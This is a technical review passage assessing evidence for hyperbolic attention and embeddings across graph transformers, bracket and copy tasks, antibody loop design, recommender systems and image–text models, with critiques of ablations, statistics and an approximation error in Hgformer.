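*BusemannFormer*, a graph transformer from November 2026, uses the query only to choose a direction. Imagine travelling from the origin a very long distance t in the query's direction. A key's depth along that direction is t minus the key's distance from the far point. In the limit, if k is the key's vector of space coordinates and v is the query's direction as a unit vector, this becomes

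depth = −ln(√c(k₀ − k·v))/√c.

The score is this depth times a learned multiplier β. Keys with equal scores lie on a horosphere, a surface like a sphere whose centre is infinitely far away. In dot-product attention, they lie on a plane perpendicular to the query.

At c = 1, a key at radius 3 has depth 3 if it lies in the query's direction, −2.3 if it lies at a right angle, and −3 if it lies in the opposite direction. The perpendicular key would have a projection of 0 in flat space, but in hyperbolic space it scores almost as low as the opposite key, because neither is on the query's branch.

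Horosphere attention can score a key higher than one that is closer to the query. For example, a query at radius 1 may have one key at the origin, at distance 1, and another at radius 5 in the query's direction, at distance 4. Distance attention scores the key at the origin higher, but horosphere attention gives it a score of 0 and the farther key a score of 5β.

As the query moves outwards, though, Lorentz-distance attention approaches horosphere attention. When the query is much farther out than the keys, its Lorentz distance to a key is approximately the query's radius minus the key's depth, by the definition of depth. The radius is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax.

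In the flat limit, the key's vector y stays fixed while c approaches 0. The time coordinate is then close to 1/√c, so √c(k₀ − k·v) ≈ 1 − √c·v·y. Since ln(1 − x) ≈ −x for small x, the depth approaches v·y, the length of the key's projection onto the query's direction.

This is a dot product with the query scaled to length 1. In standard attention, a longer query produces sharper attention weights, but here its length has no effect. Multiplying each query's scores by ‖q‖/√d would recover the scaled dot product. The log-depth version of BusemannFormer restores some of the dependence on query length by multiplying the score by 1 + γ ln q₀, where γ is learned and starts at about 0.05.

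The horosphere score is a useful control because it becomes a projection onto the query's direction in the flat limit. Comparing it with that projection therefore tests the effect of curvature without also switching from a product to a distance.

### Ten seeds on five graphs

The researchers behind *BusemannFormer* compared five scores while holding the other settings fixed, with ten seeds for each. The task was to classify nodes. The table gives means and standard deviations, using an F1 score that weights the classes equally for Disease and accuracy for the other graphs:

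| Score | Disease | Airport | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 91.87 ± 2.35 | 92.28 ± 0.53 | 76.48 ± 0.92 | 67.47 ± 1.01 | 76.71 ± 1.08 |
| Squared hyperbolic distance | 91.20 ± 2.91 | 92.01 ± 1.28 | 77.02 ± 0.85 | 66.65 ± 1.49 | 76.39 ± 0.82 |
| Horosphere | 90.17 ± 2.48 | 92.30 ± 1.30 | 77.37 ± 0.85 | 66.95 ± 1.19 | 76.79 ± 0.89 |
| Horosphere, log-depth | 92.66 ± 3.16 | 91.53 ± 1.40 | 75.37 ± 1.43 | 66.67 ± 1.63 | 76.31 ± 0.88 |
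| Horosphere, both directions | 90.03 ± 3.43 | 91.36 ± 1.01 | 77.34 ± 0.87 | 66.94 ± 1.23 | 76.37 ± 0.91 |

The dot product here uses only the space coordinates. It scored higher than hyperbolic distance on four of the five graphs, including Disease, which is a tree, but all the differences are small compared with the noise. If we treat the two sets of ten runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of hyperbolic distance is about −3.3 to +1.9 points on Disease, −1.2 to +0.7 on Airport, and −0.3 to +1.4 on Cora. The intervals for Citeseer and PubMed also include 0.

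These intervals are consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm, but they make a large benefit on these graphs unlikely, such as two points on Airport or Cora. All scores used the same seeds and splits, so intervals from paired differences might be narrower, especially on Disease and Airport, where each seed also changes the data split. Those intervals would still describe variation between runs on one graph, not what would happen on a new graph.

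The comparison isolates the effect of the score well, because every version shares the rest of the network. As the previous section argued, most of that network is flat, because its linear layers, normalisation and residual connections change only the space coordinates and then recompute the time coordinate. The exceptions are the average, which is the Lorentz centroid, and the final classifier.

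However, the temperature may not be matched. The multiplier starts at √d, which is 4 for these 16-dimensional heads and suits the logarithmic horosphere score. If the dot product used the same starting value, its scores were initially scaled to 16 times their size in a standard layer, which divides by 4 instead of multiplying, so its attention began much sharper. The multiplier is learned, so training could have corrected this.

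Each node also attends only to nodes within two steps of it, or about 60 keys per query on PubMed. In a tree, this means the score is never used to compare nearby branches with remote ones. The ablation also has no version that weights these keys equally, so it does not show how much the choice of score could have mattered.

Other design choices had much larger effects. In the paper's main results, the log-depth model scored 80.94% on Cora and a Euclidean transformer scored 76.58%. With the log-depth model's graph-network branch turned off, as in the table, its score fell to 75.37%. On Airport, the log-depth model without that branch scored 91.53% in the table above but 61.49% in a separate component test. The paper does not explain this 30-point gap, which is far larger than any difference between the scoring methods.

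The researchers also tried a horosphere term on a much larger task, ogbn-arxiv, in which the model predicts the subject of each of 169,343 papers in a citation graph. They added the term to Hypformer's linear attention and ran five paired seeds. Accuracy was 72.91% with the term and 72.95% without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.28 to +0.21 points. The term also made the model 38% slower at inference.

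### Brackets, copying and text

*Fisher-Rao Geodesic Attention* reports the largest clear gain for hyperbolic distance in a matched test. Its layer represents each query and key as a Gaussian distribution with a mean vector and a single width. The score is the negative squared distance between the two distributions. That distance is exactly the hyperbolic distance in half-space coordinates, with the mean as the horizontal position and the width as the height. The value vectors remain Euclidean, and the two versions of the model have 415,000 and 413,000 parameters.

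The main task uses strings of nested round and square brackets. After "([", for example, the only correct closing bracket is "]", so the model must track which brackets are still open. The researchers trained on strings of 20 to 60 symbols and tested on strings of 80 to 120. Over 20 paired seeds, accuracy in choosing the closing bracket was 2.1 percentage points higher with hyperbolic distance than with the dot product (confidence interval 1.7 to 2.5), and it was higher with every seed.

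The plain hyperbolic distance, as used in the Lorentz score, also gained 2.1 points over the dot product, averaged over five seeds, so squaring the distance is not essential.

Hyperbolic distance was still more accurate than the dot product when both models used rotary position encoding, but the gain fell to 1.8 points. Switching to rotary encoding raised the dot-product model's accuracy from about 86% to 91%, a larger gain than switching to hyperbolic distance gave with the original encoding.

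The test is not fully fair to the dot product, whose temperature was fixed while the hyperbolic layer learned a temperature and a width for each query and key. Both used the same untuned learning rate and trained for only five passes through the data. A dot product with a learned temperature might have narrowed the gap.

Several further results suggest that the gain does not come from representing a tree. If it did, it should increase with nesting depth. In a version with four types of bracket, hyperbolic distance gained 3.1 points at depths up to 4 and at depths of 5 to 8, but only 1.6 points at depths of 9 or more. The researchers had planned in advance to test the hypothesis that the gain is larger at greater depth, and they reject it.

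Hyperbolic distance also outperformed the dot product on a task with no hierarchy, where the model had to copy a random sequence. With rotary encoding, the model copied 92.9% of the symbols correctly at the training length using hyperbolic distance and 90.1% using the dot product. On longer sequences, the figures were 43.4% and 37.9%.

Slow growth of the score may explain much of the benefit. In one variant, the researchers fixed the widths of all the Gaussians, which puts every query and key on the same horosphere. The score then depends only on the Euclidean distance between the means, through the arsinh function in the third row of this section's first table. This variant reached 87.7%, compared with 85.8% for the dot product and 88.4% for the full hyperbolic score. It therefore achieved about 70% of the gain without using height, although these runs used different seeds.

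Another control kept the Gaussian widths but replaced hyperbolic distance with a flat one, the Wasserstein distance. It scored 86.9%, 1.5 points below hyperbolic distance over five seeds. The comparison changes both the curvature and how fast the distance grows, because Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to the separation between the means, while hyperbolic distance grows only logarithmically.

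On natural text, the dot product did better at the length used in training. The researchers trained character-level models on Python code, English software manuals and Spanish medical guidelines. The hyperbolic models needed 0.017 to 0.040 more bits per character, a difference of about 1% or less. With only three seeds, the result for code at equal length was uncertain.

The order sometimes reversed on longer passages. At four times the training length, hyperbolic distance used 0.084 fewer bits per character than dot products on code and 0.058 fewer on the manuals, with no difference on the guidelines. The result for code came on the third attempt, after the researchers capped the length of the mean vectors to stop some runs from deteriorating. The models were very weak, and on the manuals they did only slightly better than a model that predicts each character from the one before it.

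### Whether the gain shrinks as models grow

Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that hyperbolic attention helps most in small models. Later comparisons give a mixed picture. The table shows the lead over dot-product attention at two sizes:

| Model and task | Change in size | Lead when smaller | Lead when larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulcehre and colleagues, translation | Tiny to base | 0.7 | 0.4 |
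| HyboNet, translation | Width 64 to 512 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Penumbral cones, ImageNet | Head width 16 to 64 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Umbral cones, ImageNet | Head width 16 to 64 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| *Fisher-Rao Geodesic Attention*, brackets | 0.4 to 19 million parameters | 2.1 | 4.7 |

The increase on brackets is based on only three seeds for the larger model. Both large models were trained on the same 10,000 strings as the small ones, at the same learning rate. The dot-product model's accuracy rose by less than two points with 46 times as many parameters, so the training settings may not have suited the larger version.

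The crowding argument predicts only that curvature should help most when each head has few dimensions. Tseng and colleagues found some support for this in translation, where cone attention with 16-dimensional queries and keys matched dot-product attention with 128-dimensional ones and used 21% fewer parameters.

The bracket experiments gave the opposite result. In a sweep of head widths with less training data, hyperbolic distance at widths of 16 and 32 was about as accurate as the dot product at twice the width. At widths of 4 and 8, it had no significant advantage even over the dot product at the same width. The researchers suggest that a narrow head may have too few dimensions to represent both a mean vector and a useful scale, but they did not confirm this.

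Most of these experiments change several aspects of model size at once. The tiny and base translation models of Gulcehre and colleagues differ in depth, total width and number of heads as well as head width. An experiment could instead vary head width by changing the number of heads while keeping depth and total width fixed. For example, a layer 256 units wide can have 4 heads of 64 dimensions, 16 heads of 16 or 64 heads of 4, all with query and key matrices of the same size. If crowding explains the benefit of hyperbolic distance, its advantage over dot-product attention with the same number of heads should grow as the heads become narrower.

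## Lorentz cross-attention in antibody design and recommendation

A hierarchy can help cross-attention only if the queries and keys both belong to it. AgForce, a model that designs antibodies, uses Lorentz distance to compare parts of an antibody with parts of its target. Hgformer, a recommender system, uses it to compare users with products. Neither provides good evidence that the geometry helps. Two versions of the AgForce paper report opposite effects from replacing hyperbolic attention with Euclidean attention, and the Hgformer ablations do not include that replacement.

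### Designing an antibody loop

An antibody is an immune protein that binds to a target, called an antigen. It touches the antigen mainly with a few short loops, and the patch they touch is called the epitope. Both proteins are chains of residues, each one of 20 amino acids. AgForce predicts the amino acid and 3D position of each residue in a loop, given the antigen and the rest of the antibody.

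The AgForce paper found that earlier models largely ignore the antigen. A model can reach a fairly low training loss just by learning how often each amino acid occurs at each position, but it then designs nearly the same loop for every target. On the most variable loop, three earlier graph networks each got 37% of the amino acids right, about what this strategy achieves, while AgForce got 40%. Cross-attention to the epitope is one of several changes in AgForce intended to make the model use the antigen.

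AgForce runs a graph network over both proteins to give each residue a feature vector. The loop residues supply the queries, and the epitope residues supply the keys and values. Four heads of 64 dimensions lift the queries and keys onto the hyperboloid at c = 1 and give each key a weight proportional to exp(−D/8). The values stay flat, so each loop residue gets a weighted sum of them. A gate controls how much of this sum passes through. The model then combines the result with the residue's own features and features from ESM-2, a pretrained protein language model, to predict the amino acid.

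Dividing by 8 makes the weights nearly equal at typical vector lengths (see the section on attention weights), so each loop residue gets nearly a plain average of the epitope. Replacing this score with standard attention therefore changes both the geometry and the sharpness of the attention weights.

### Whether binding forms a hierarchy

AgForce suggests that hyperbolic distance should suit binding because the overall shape of the epitope constrains the choice of individual amino acids. That is a relation between a whole and its parts, but each query and key in the layer is a single residue, and no residue is the parent of another.

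The graph network's three virtual nodes are closer to a higher level, since they connect to every residue in the epitope and in the loops and can collect information about the whole binding site. The attention layer does not use these nodes as keys, although their information can reach the residues' feature vectors.

The reported scores measure the quality of the designed loops, so they do not show whether the residues form a tree. Testing for a hierarchy would require specifying which residues or regions are parents of which others, then checking whether the learned distances match those parent-child relations.

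### Two versions of the ablation

Both versions of the paper test the layer by replacing it with Euclidean multihead attention. The version that appears to be earlier includes a checklist for submission to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Four of the scores in the table concern the interface, where the two proteins meet:

- Contact recovery (fnat) is the share of the real contacts that the design reproduces.
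- Interface error is how far the residues lie from their true positions, in ångströms (Å).
- DockQ combines several measures of binding quality into one score.
- Epitope F1 shows how well the loop touches the right part of the antigen.

The fifth, effective vocabulary, is roughly the number of different amino acids that the designs use. It is 15.5 for natural loops.

| Score | Earlier, hyperbolic | Earlier, Euclidean | Later, hyperbolic | Later, Euclidean |
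|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact recovery | 0.671 | 0.634 | 0.530 | 0.540 |
| DockQ | 0.740 | 0.723 | 0.656 | 0.657 |
| Epitope F1 | 0.774 | 0.759 | 0.683 | 0.714 |
| Interface error (Å) | 1.295 | 1.345 | 1.543 | 1.568 |
| Effective vocabulary | 9.4 | – | 8.06 | 8.73 |

In the earlier version, hyperbolic attention did better on all four interface scores. In the later one, Euclidean attention did better on everything except interface error, where the difference was under 2%.

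Contact recovery is 0.141 lower in the later version's full model than in the earlier one's, a gap almost four times the larger of the two differences between a full model and its Euclidean counterpart. The versions may differ in their methods as well as their training runs, so this gap does not isolate noise between runs. Still, it shows that a result from one configuration may not carry over to another.

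The earlier result is uncertain. Contact recovery had a standard deviation of 0.25 across the 292 test cases. If we treat the two models' scores as independent and equally spread, the 95% confidence interval for the hyperbolic advantage of 0.037 runs from about −0.004 to 0.078. A paired comparison might give a narrower interval because both models designed loops for the same cases. Neither interval would account for variation between training runs.

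The other ablations in the earlier version also suggest caution. The researchers removed or replaced several components, and contact recovery fell to between 0.626 and 0.639 each time. The drops could be this similar because every component matters about equally. But the full model could also have had a lucky run, or its settings, many of which the researchers chose by a search, could have suited it better than the altered models.

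RefineGNN, an earlier model that receives no information about the antigen, recovered 65% of the contacts, less than the full AgForce model but more than the version with Euclidean attention. Contact recovery is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has compared the loop with the epitope.

The interface scores are a doubtful test of the attention layer for a more basic reason. In the algorithm printed in the earlier version, the graph network predicts the positions directly, before the attention layer. The contacts depend only on the positions of one carbon atom per residue, so the attention layer has no effect on these scores when the trained model designs a loop. It can affect them only during training, when its gradients help train the graph network.

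The predicted amino acids do pass through the attention layer. In the earlier version, Euclidean attention lowered the share of correct amino acids from 39.5% to 38.8%, and from 21.3% to 20.1% at positions that touch the antigen. Both drops are small compared with the variation between test cases. Perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the true amino acids (lower is better), rose from 2.95 to 3.09. That rise is large compared with the variation between cases, but removing one of the training losses lowered perplexity by about three times as much, to 2.54.

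Removing framework dropout, which hides parts of the antibody during training, lowered contact recovery by 0.041 and DockQ by 0.019, while replacing hyperbolic attention lowered them by 0.037 and 0.017. These results do not quite support the researchers' conclusion in the earlier version that hyperbolic attention contributed most to binding quality. The evidence better fits their other conclusion, that the loss function and the output layer matter more than the design of the encoder.

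### What would settle the antibody result

A decisive test would follow the rules in the previous section. It would run both versions on the same ten or more seeds and give each a learned temperature, with the hyperbolic score starting near −8D. The main outcome should be the share of amino acids predicted correctly at the contact positions, because that prediction uses the attention layer and depends on the antigen.

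A third version, with equal weights for all the epitope residues, would show whether the model needs more than a summary of the epitope. Another useful test would be to swap in an epitope from a different antigen, but only in the trained model's attention layer. If the predictions barely change, the layer contributes little, whatever its geometry.

### Hyperbolic recommendation before Hgformer

Recommender systems often learn only from a record of which users chose which items. This record forms a graph with edges only between users and items. A few items are very popular and most are not, and researchers often take this skew as a sign of hierarchy.

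*HGCF* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) combined a graph network with hyperbolic distance for this task. The model represents each user and item as a point on the hyperboloid, then maps all the points to the tangent space at the origin. In each round, it adds the average vector of the items a user chose to that user's vector, and does the same for each item with the users who chose it. After several rounds, it sums the results and maps them back to the hyperboloid. The rounds use no learned matrices. According to the *HRCF* paper (2022), which presents a later model of the same kind, such matrices do not help when users and items start without any attributes.

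Training uses a margin ranking loss. For a user u, an item i that the user chose and a random item j that the user did not choose, the loss is

max(D(u,i)² − D(u,j)² + m, 0),

where m is the margin. The loss pulls chosen items in and pushes others away until the gap in squared distance reaches m. Sun and colleagues argue that hyperbolic space can spread more items out within a given margin, so dissimilar items are less likely to end up close together.

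HGCF does all its averaging in one tangent space, so its graph network is flat. Curvature affects only the starting points, the loss and the final ranking by hyperbolic distance. HGCF is therefore mainly a test of using hyperbolic distance in the output.

The size of its advantage over LightGCN, a similar flat network, depends on who ran the comparison. The usual measure is Recall@20, the share of a user's hidden items that appear among the top 20 recommendations. The original results, as quoted by Alvarado, are 13.2% against LightGCN's 12.5% on Amazon-Book, a relative gain of 6%, and 8.8% against 8.7% on Yelp, a gain of 2%. In the comparison in *Hgformer*, the scores on Amazon-Book are 10.9% and 9.1%, a gain of 20%. The gap between the two Amazon-Book gains may come from differences in data preparation, in how well each team tuned LightGCN, or both.

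### Hgformer's cross-attention

A graph network passes information only between nodes within a few steps of each other. Hgformer adds attention between every user and every item, whether or not they have interacted. Users supply the queries and items supply the keys and values, and a second pass reverses the roles. Hgformer omits attention among users and among items, on the grounds that this would add noise.

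The model places each user and item on the hyperboloid with the exponential map. It produces queries, keys and values by applying matrices in the tangent space at the origin. *Hgformer* first defines the attention score as an increasing function of −D, then replaces it with the Lorentz inner product:

weight_j = exp(⟨q,k_j⟩/τ) / Σ_m exp(⟨q,k_m⟩/τ)

This gives the same weights as the squared Lorentzian distance with temperature 2τ. The output is the Lorentz centroid of the values, and a second centroid combines the heads.

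On Amazon Book, with 211,170 users and 163,789 items, one head would have to compute about 35 billion scores. Hgformer avoids this with random features. It draws m random vectors ω from a standard normal distribution and replaces each query or key, with space coordinates x, by the list

φ(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/2τ)/√m · [exp(ω₁·x/√τ), …, exp(ω_m·x/√τ)].

These lists allow the same linear-time calculation as in Hypformer.

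However, these features do not approximate the Lorentz inner product. The average of exp(ω·a) over the random vectors ω is exp(‖a‖²/2). Setting a = (q + k)/√τ and multiplying by the factors in front shows that the average of φ(q)·φ(k) is exp(q·k/τ), where q·k includes only the space coordinates. The hyperbolic score should be exp((q·k − q₀k₀)/τ). The proof in *Hgformer* drops the factor exp(−q₀k₀/τ) on the grounds that the resulting error is small.

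When c = 1, τ = 1, and the query and key are both at the origin, the true value is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, but the approximation is exactly 1 for any number of random vectors. The published error bound shrinks to zero as that number grows, so the bound cannot be correct.

The softmax does not remove the error, because k₀ differs between keys. Suppose a query has norm 1, one key is at the origin, and another key has norm 3 and is perpendicular to the query. The Lorentz inner product gives the key at the origin 21 times the weight of the other, but the approximation gives them equal weight on average.

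If the code follows the printed formula, Hgformer's fast attention approximates ordinary dot-product attention on the space coordinates, so its comparison between users and items is not hyperbolic, though its average still is. A correct version would include the time coordinates as the extra coordinate described in the section on attention weights, and draw random vectors with one more component.

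### Results and missing controls

Hgformer was more accurate than the earlier models on most measures. The table shows Recall@10 in percent. Density is the share of all possible user–item pairs that appear in the data.

| Dataset | Density | LightGCN | Best earlier hyperbolic model | Hgformer | Gain over LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Book | 0.015% | 5.81 | 7.66 | 9.01 | 55% |
| Amazon CD | 0.024% | 7.70 | 8.26 | 9.77 | 27% |
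| Douban Book | 0.140% | 13.13 | 13.88 | 14.62 | 11% |
| Amazon Movie | 0.150% | 7.02 | 7.61 | 8.03 | 14% |
| Douban Music | 0.176% | 12.58 | 12.76 | 13.86 | 10% |
| Douban Movie | 0.459% | 13.39 | 13.93 | 14.05 | 5% |

Hgformer's gain over LightGCN is largest on the sparsest data and smallest on the densest. This could be because hyperbolic distances suit sparse data better, or because attention of any kind helps more when users have few neighbours in the graph. On Douban Movie, Hgformer scored slightly lower than HRCF on NDCG@10 (0.132 against 0.134), which gives more credit for placing relevant items near the top.

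In Hgformer's ablations, removing the graph network lowered the scores most, and removing the attention layer also lowered them. On Douban Book, removing attention reduced Recall@10 from 14.62% to 13.68%. Another ablation swapped the graph network, which averages neighbours using the Lorentz centroid, for the one from HGCF. No ablation replaced the cross-attention with a Euclidean version, so the results show that attention helped but not whether its hyperbolic geometry did.

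Hgformer also gives attention less weight than its graph network. It combines the two outputs as a weighted average in the tangent space at the origin, and it worked best with a weight of 0.2 to 0.3 on the attention output.

### Radius as popularity

In a recommender, an item's distance from the origin may reflect its popularity rather than its place in a hierarchy, because the loss pulls an item towards every user who chose it. Suppose that c = 1 and all users lie 5 units from the origin. An item chosen by one user can sit at that user's position. For an item chosen by two users in perpendicular directions, the point with the smallest total squared distance to them is their midpoint, which is only 0.88 from the origin, compared with 3.54 in flat space. An item chosen by users in every direction ends up at the origin, even if there is no category tree.

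*Scalable Hyperbolic Recommender Systems* (2019) shows this effect in a small simulation. After the researchers added an item that all six users had bought, the model placed it near the origin. They describe the item as higher in the product hierarchy, but the data recorded only who bought what.

Larger datasets show a similar pattern. *HAKG* (2022) finds that less popular fashion items lie farther from the origin, and treats this as evidence that the model uses the extra room in hyperbolic space. In *A Fashion Item Recommendation Model in Hyperbolic Space* (2024), the correlation between an item's norm and its number of purchases is −0.36, so a linear relation with purchases would explain about 13% of the variation in the norms. A linear correlation may understate the link because purchase counts are usually very uneven, but popularity is probably not the only influence on an item's distance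 from the origin.

The relation between radius and popularity also does not always appear by itself. *Review-Based Hyperbolic Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2024) plots 1,000 items from a music dataset and finds almost no relation between their radius and their number of interactions. The relation became clear only after the researchers added a normalisation step based on that number. A clear relation in such a plot can therefore result from a rule in the model.

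Users and items do not have a consistent order either. The fashion model placed items near the origin and users far out, whereas *Hyperbolic Neural Collaborative Recommender* (2021) found users closer to the origin than items. It also compared hyperbolic and Euclidean versions of the same recommender. Both showed what the paper interprets as a hierarchy, though it was clearer in the hyperbolic version, so an ordering by radius does not require curvature.

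*Hgformer* reports that hyperbolic models recommended more tail items (those outside the most popular 20%) than LightGCN, which suggests that they don't simply favour popular items. Head items, the most popular 20%, made up 97.8% of LightGCN's recommendations on Amazon CD and 99.5% on Douban Music. *HICF* (2022) also found that hyperbolic models put more emphasis on tail items than Euclidean models do, and only modest emphasis on head items.

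Hgformer recommended a larger share of the relevant tail items (higher recall) than two other hyperbolic models, but the comparison did not include a flat model, so it does not show whether curvature improves these recommendations.

A flat model can also represent popularity separately from taste. For a given user u, ranking items by Lorentz distance is the same as ranking them by

u·i − u₀i₀,

where u·i covers the space coordinates and the second term is the penalty on long keys, applied here to items. A flat model could instead use u·i + b_i, with one learned number b_i for each item. The main difference is that u₀ makes the hyperbolic penalty stronger for users farther from the origin. Alvarado recommends a control of this kind, with the same negative samples, and separate scores for popular and rare items and for more and less active users.

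Alvarado also proposes rewiring the graph by swapping records. If Ana chose a novel and Ben chose a cookbook, the swap gives Ana the cookbook and Ben the novel. Every user and item keeps the same number of interactions, but repeated swaps gradually destroy communities and categories. The researcher would retrain the hyperbolic model and the flat model with popularity terms at several levels of rewiring. If the hyperbolic advantage persists after extensive rewiring, popularity is the more likely explanation. If it shrinks as the categories disappear, the model was probably using relations between items that popularity does not capture.

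## Separating the effect of curvature from the effect of training

A trained model may place general concepts near the origin because hyperbolic space suits tree-like data, because its loss function rewards that order, or because of a side effect such as popularity. A hyperbolic model may also score higher only because its training was more stable. Image–text models are useful for separating these causes because researchers have retrained several of them in flat space with the same data and losses. The hyperbolic versions use hyperbolic distance at the output instead of inside attention, but they turn it into weights in the same way.

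### The losses in MERU and HyCoCLIP

MERU (2023) builds on CLIP, a flat model that learns to match images with captions. One network turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. MERU then places both vectors on the hyperboloid with the exponential map.

Its distance loss works on a batch of matched pairs. For caption t_i and the images v_j in the batch, the loss is

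−ln[ exp(−D(t_i,v_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(−D(t_i,v_j)/τ) ].

The fraction is the attention weight the caption would give its own image if the caption were the query and all the images in the batch were the keys. The loss falls as that image gets closer to the caption relative to the other images. MERU adds the same loss with captions and images swapped.

MERU also treats a caption as more general than its image, since "a dog" fits many photographs. A cone loss therefore pushes each image into its caption's entailment cone, the region meant for more specific descendants. The loss is max(0, α − ηψ), where α is the angle at the caption between the outward direction and the direction to the image, and η adjusts the width of the cone. The half-angle ψ is the one from the first section with K = 0.1:

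ψ = arcsin(0.2/u), with u = sinh(√c·r).

Here r is the caption's radius, and u equals √c times the length of its space coordinates. If u is 0.2 or less, the half-angle is 90 degrees.

HyCoCLIP (2025) adds labelled boxes, each pairing a crop of the image with a phrase such as "a dog". It treats the crop as more general than the full image and the phrase as more general than the full caption, and applies both losses to these pairs too. Two later models build on HyCoCLIP. PHyCLIP splits each vector across 64 small hyperboloids, and ARGENT penalises the angle α directly, without a cone.

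### Removing the exponential map

In *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026) trained all four models on CC3M, a set of about three million image–caption pairs, using a small and a base-sized image transformer. The models learned their curvature, which started at c = 1 and could not fall below 0.1. It reached that limit within the first tenth of training.

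The researchers then deleted the exponential map from the finished models and ranked candidates by the Euclidean distance between the flat vectors. Average accuracy over 16 classification tests changed by at most 0.09 percentage points, and average retrieval by at most 0.23. The largest change on any single benchmark was 0.7 points. In the published MERU and HyCoCLIP models, which were trained on far more data, the same change moved no score by more than about half a point.

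This is because the radii are small. In the published models that Kim and colleagues measured, the average vector had a length r of less than one. With c = 0.1, √c·r for that vector is below 0.3, and the exponential map stretches distances by at most about 1.5%.

### Training the same losses in flat space

Deleting the map from a finished model cannot rule out an effect of curvature on training, so Byrman and colleagues also trained a flat version of each model from scratch. They replaced Lorentz distance with Euclidean distance and measured α as an ordinary angle. The flat cones have half-angle arcsin(0.63/‖x‖), which nearly matches the hyperbolic cones at c = 0.1. The data, loss weights, training schedule and learned temperature stayed the same.

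The table shows two of their measures. Retrieval is the average of eight scores, each the percentage of searches that find a correct match among the top five or ten results. Tree error is the average number of edges in WordNet between the predicted class and the true one, so lower is better.

| Model | Retrieval, flat | Retrieval, hyperbolic | Tree error, flat | Tree error, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
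| MERU, small | 45.7 | 44.8 | 6.44 | 6.58 |
| MERU, base | 50.0 | 49.2 | 6.09 | 6.22 |
| HyCoCLIP, small | 47.0 | 50.1 | 6.03 | 5.85 |
| HyCoCLIP, base | 53.3 | 52.5 | 5.51 | 5.72 |
| ARGENT, small | 49.6 | 48.3 | 5.96 | 5.93 |
| ARGENT, base | 53.0 | 52.6 | 5.58 | 5.66 |
| PHyCLIP, small | 49.8 | 49.3 | 5.92 | 6.00 |
| PHyCLIP, base | 53.5 | 52.4 | 5.59 | 5.75 |

The flat version had better average retrieval in seven of the eight pairs and better average classification in six. Across five hierarchy measures and eight pairs, it scored better in 30 comparisons, worse in 9 and the same in 1. The flat models also placed captions, phrases, crops and images at nearly the same radii as the hyperbolic models did, so the training losses can produce this ordering by radius without curvature.

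All nine hyperbolic wins on hierarchy came from two small models. Small ARGENT won four of the five measures by tiny margins. Small HyCoCLIP won all five, as well as all eight retrieval scores, the latter by 3.1 points on average. The small HyCoCLIP pair doesn't fit well with Byrman and colleagues' description of the scores as tightly clustered.

They trained each configuration only once, so the exception could be chance. For comparison, three runs of base-sized HyCoCLIP by Kim and colleagues, on a larger dataset, differed by 0.9 points in average retrieval. The exception could also come from early training, before c reached its limit, when the space was noticeably curved. Repeating the small HyCoCLIP pair with several seeds would take little compute and would settle whether the exception is chance.

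In the same table, the loss and the extra labels affect the tree error more than the geometry does. In flat space, moving from MERU to HyCoCLIP lowers the error by 0.41 for the small model and 0.58 for the base model, while switching geometry changes it by at most 0.21.

### Why the curvature disappears

Kim and colleagues audited seven published versions of MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP. They also retrained the three models on 13.1 million image–text pairs, with three seeds for each base-sized model. The largest u they found for any image in a finished model was 0.37. At that value, the exponential map stretches distances by 2.2%, while a 10% stretch requires u of about 0.84.

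Part of the cause is that the model can reduce the cone loss by lowering the curvature, without learning which concept is more general. Suppose a caption's flat vector is 0.6 units long. At c = 1, u is 0.64 and the cone's half-angle is 18 degrees. At c = 0.1, u falls to 0.19 and the half-angle widens to 90 degrees, so an image that was outside the cone can now fall inside it.

Kim and colleagues measured how strongly each loss pushed on the curvature c in six training runs. While c was falling, the cone loss pushed it down at every step, typically with 10 to 140 times the strength of the distance loss, depending on the run. Without the cone loss, c still fell to 0.1, but it took about 10,000 steps instead of about 7,400, so the shortcut is not the only cause of the fall.

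The lower limit on c was not keeping the models flat either. When the researchers lowered it from 0.1 to 0.001, base-sized HyCoCLIP settled at c ≈ 0.009 and its image vectors became about three times as long, but its u hardly changed, from 0.202 to 0.195. Retrieval improved by 0.7 to 1.6 points on the four scores they compared, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.35 points.

The caption cones in the published models are fully open, or nearly so. A fully open cone has a half-angle of 90 degrees and contains everything on the outward side of the caption, so the common finding that almost every image lies in its caption's cone is weak evidence.

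### Checking whether radius tracks generality

A nearly flat model could still place general concepts closer to the origin. To test this, Kim and colleagues paired each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 with the broader class it belongs to. They counted how often the specific class had the longer vector, then shuffled the pairs and counted again. The shuffle is a useful control because longer prompts might produce longer vectors, which would place "dolphin" farther out than many broader classes, whether or not it belongs to them.

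No published hyperbolic model ordered the true pairs detectably better than the shuffled ones. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 13.5 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a small one.

Other tests did find some order. Base-sized MERU showed a small difference in vector length between general and specific classes within branches. In the hyperbolic models, full captions lay farther from the origin than the phrases for their own boxes more often than chance would predict. CLIP showed the opposite pattern, but it was trained without a cone loss, so this comparison does not separate the effect of geometry from the effect of training.

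Most of the information about the taxonomy was in the angles between vectors. For pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, the correlation between angle and distance in WordNet was 0.37 for CLIP and 0.49 for MERU at base size. The highest correlation, 0.51, came from the HyCoCLIP models with c ≈ 0.009. Adding differences in vector length to the prediction explained at most another 0.3% of the variance.

Hyperbolic geometry also did not predict which models could find images from broad categories. On these coarse queries, base-sized HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP had an average precision of 0.33 to 0.34, while CLIP and MERU had 0.18 to 0.19. The two better models had used box labels, but they also differ from the others in other ways, so Kim and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the labels alone.

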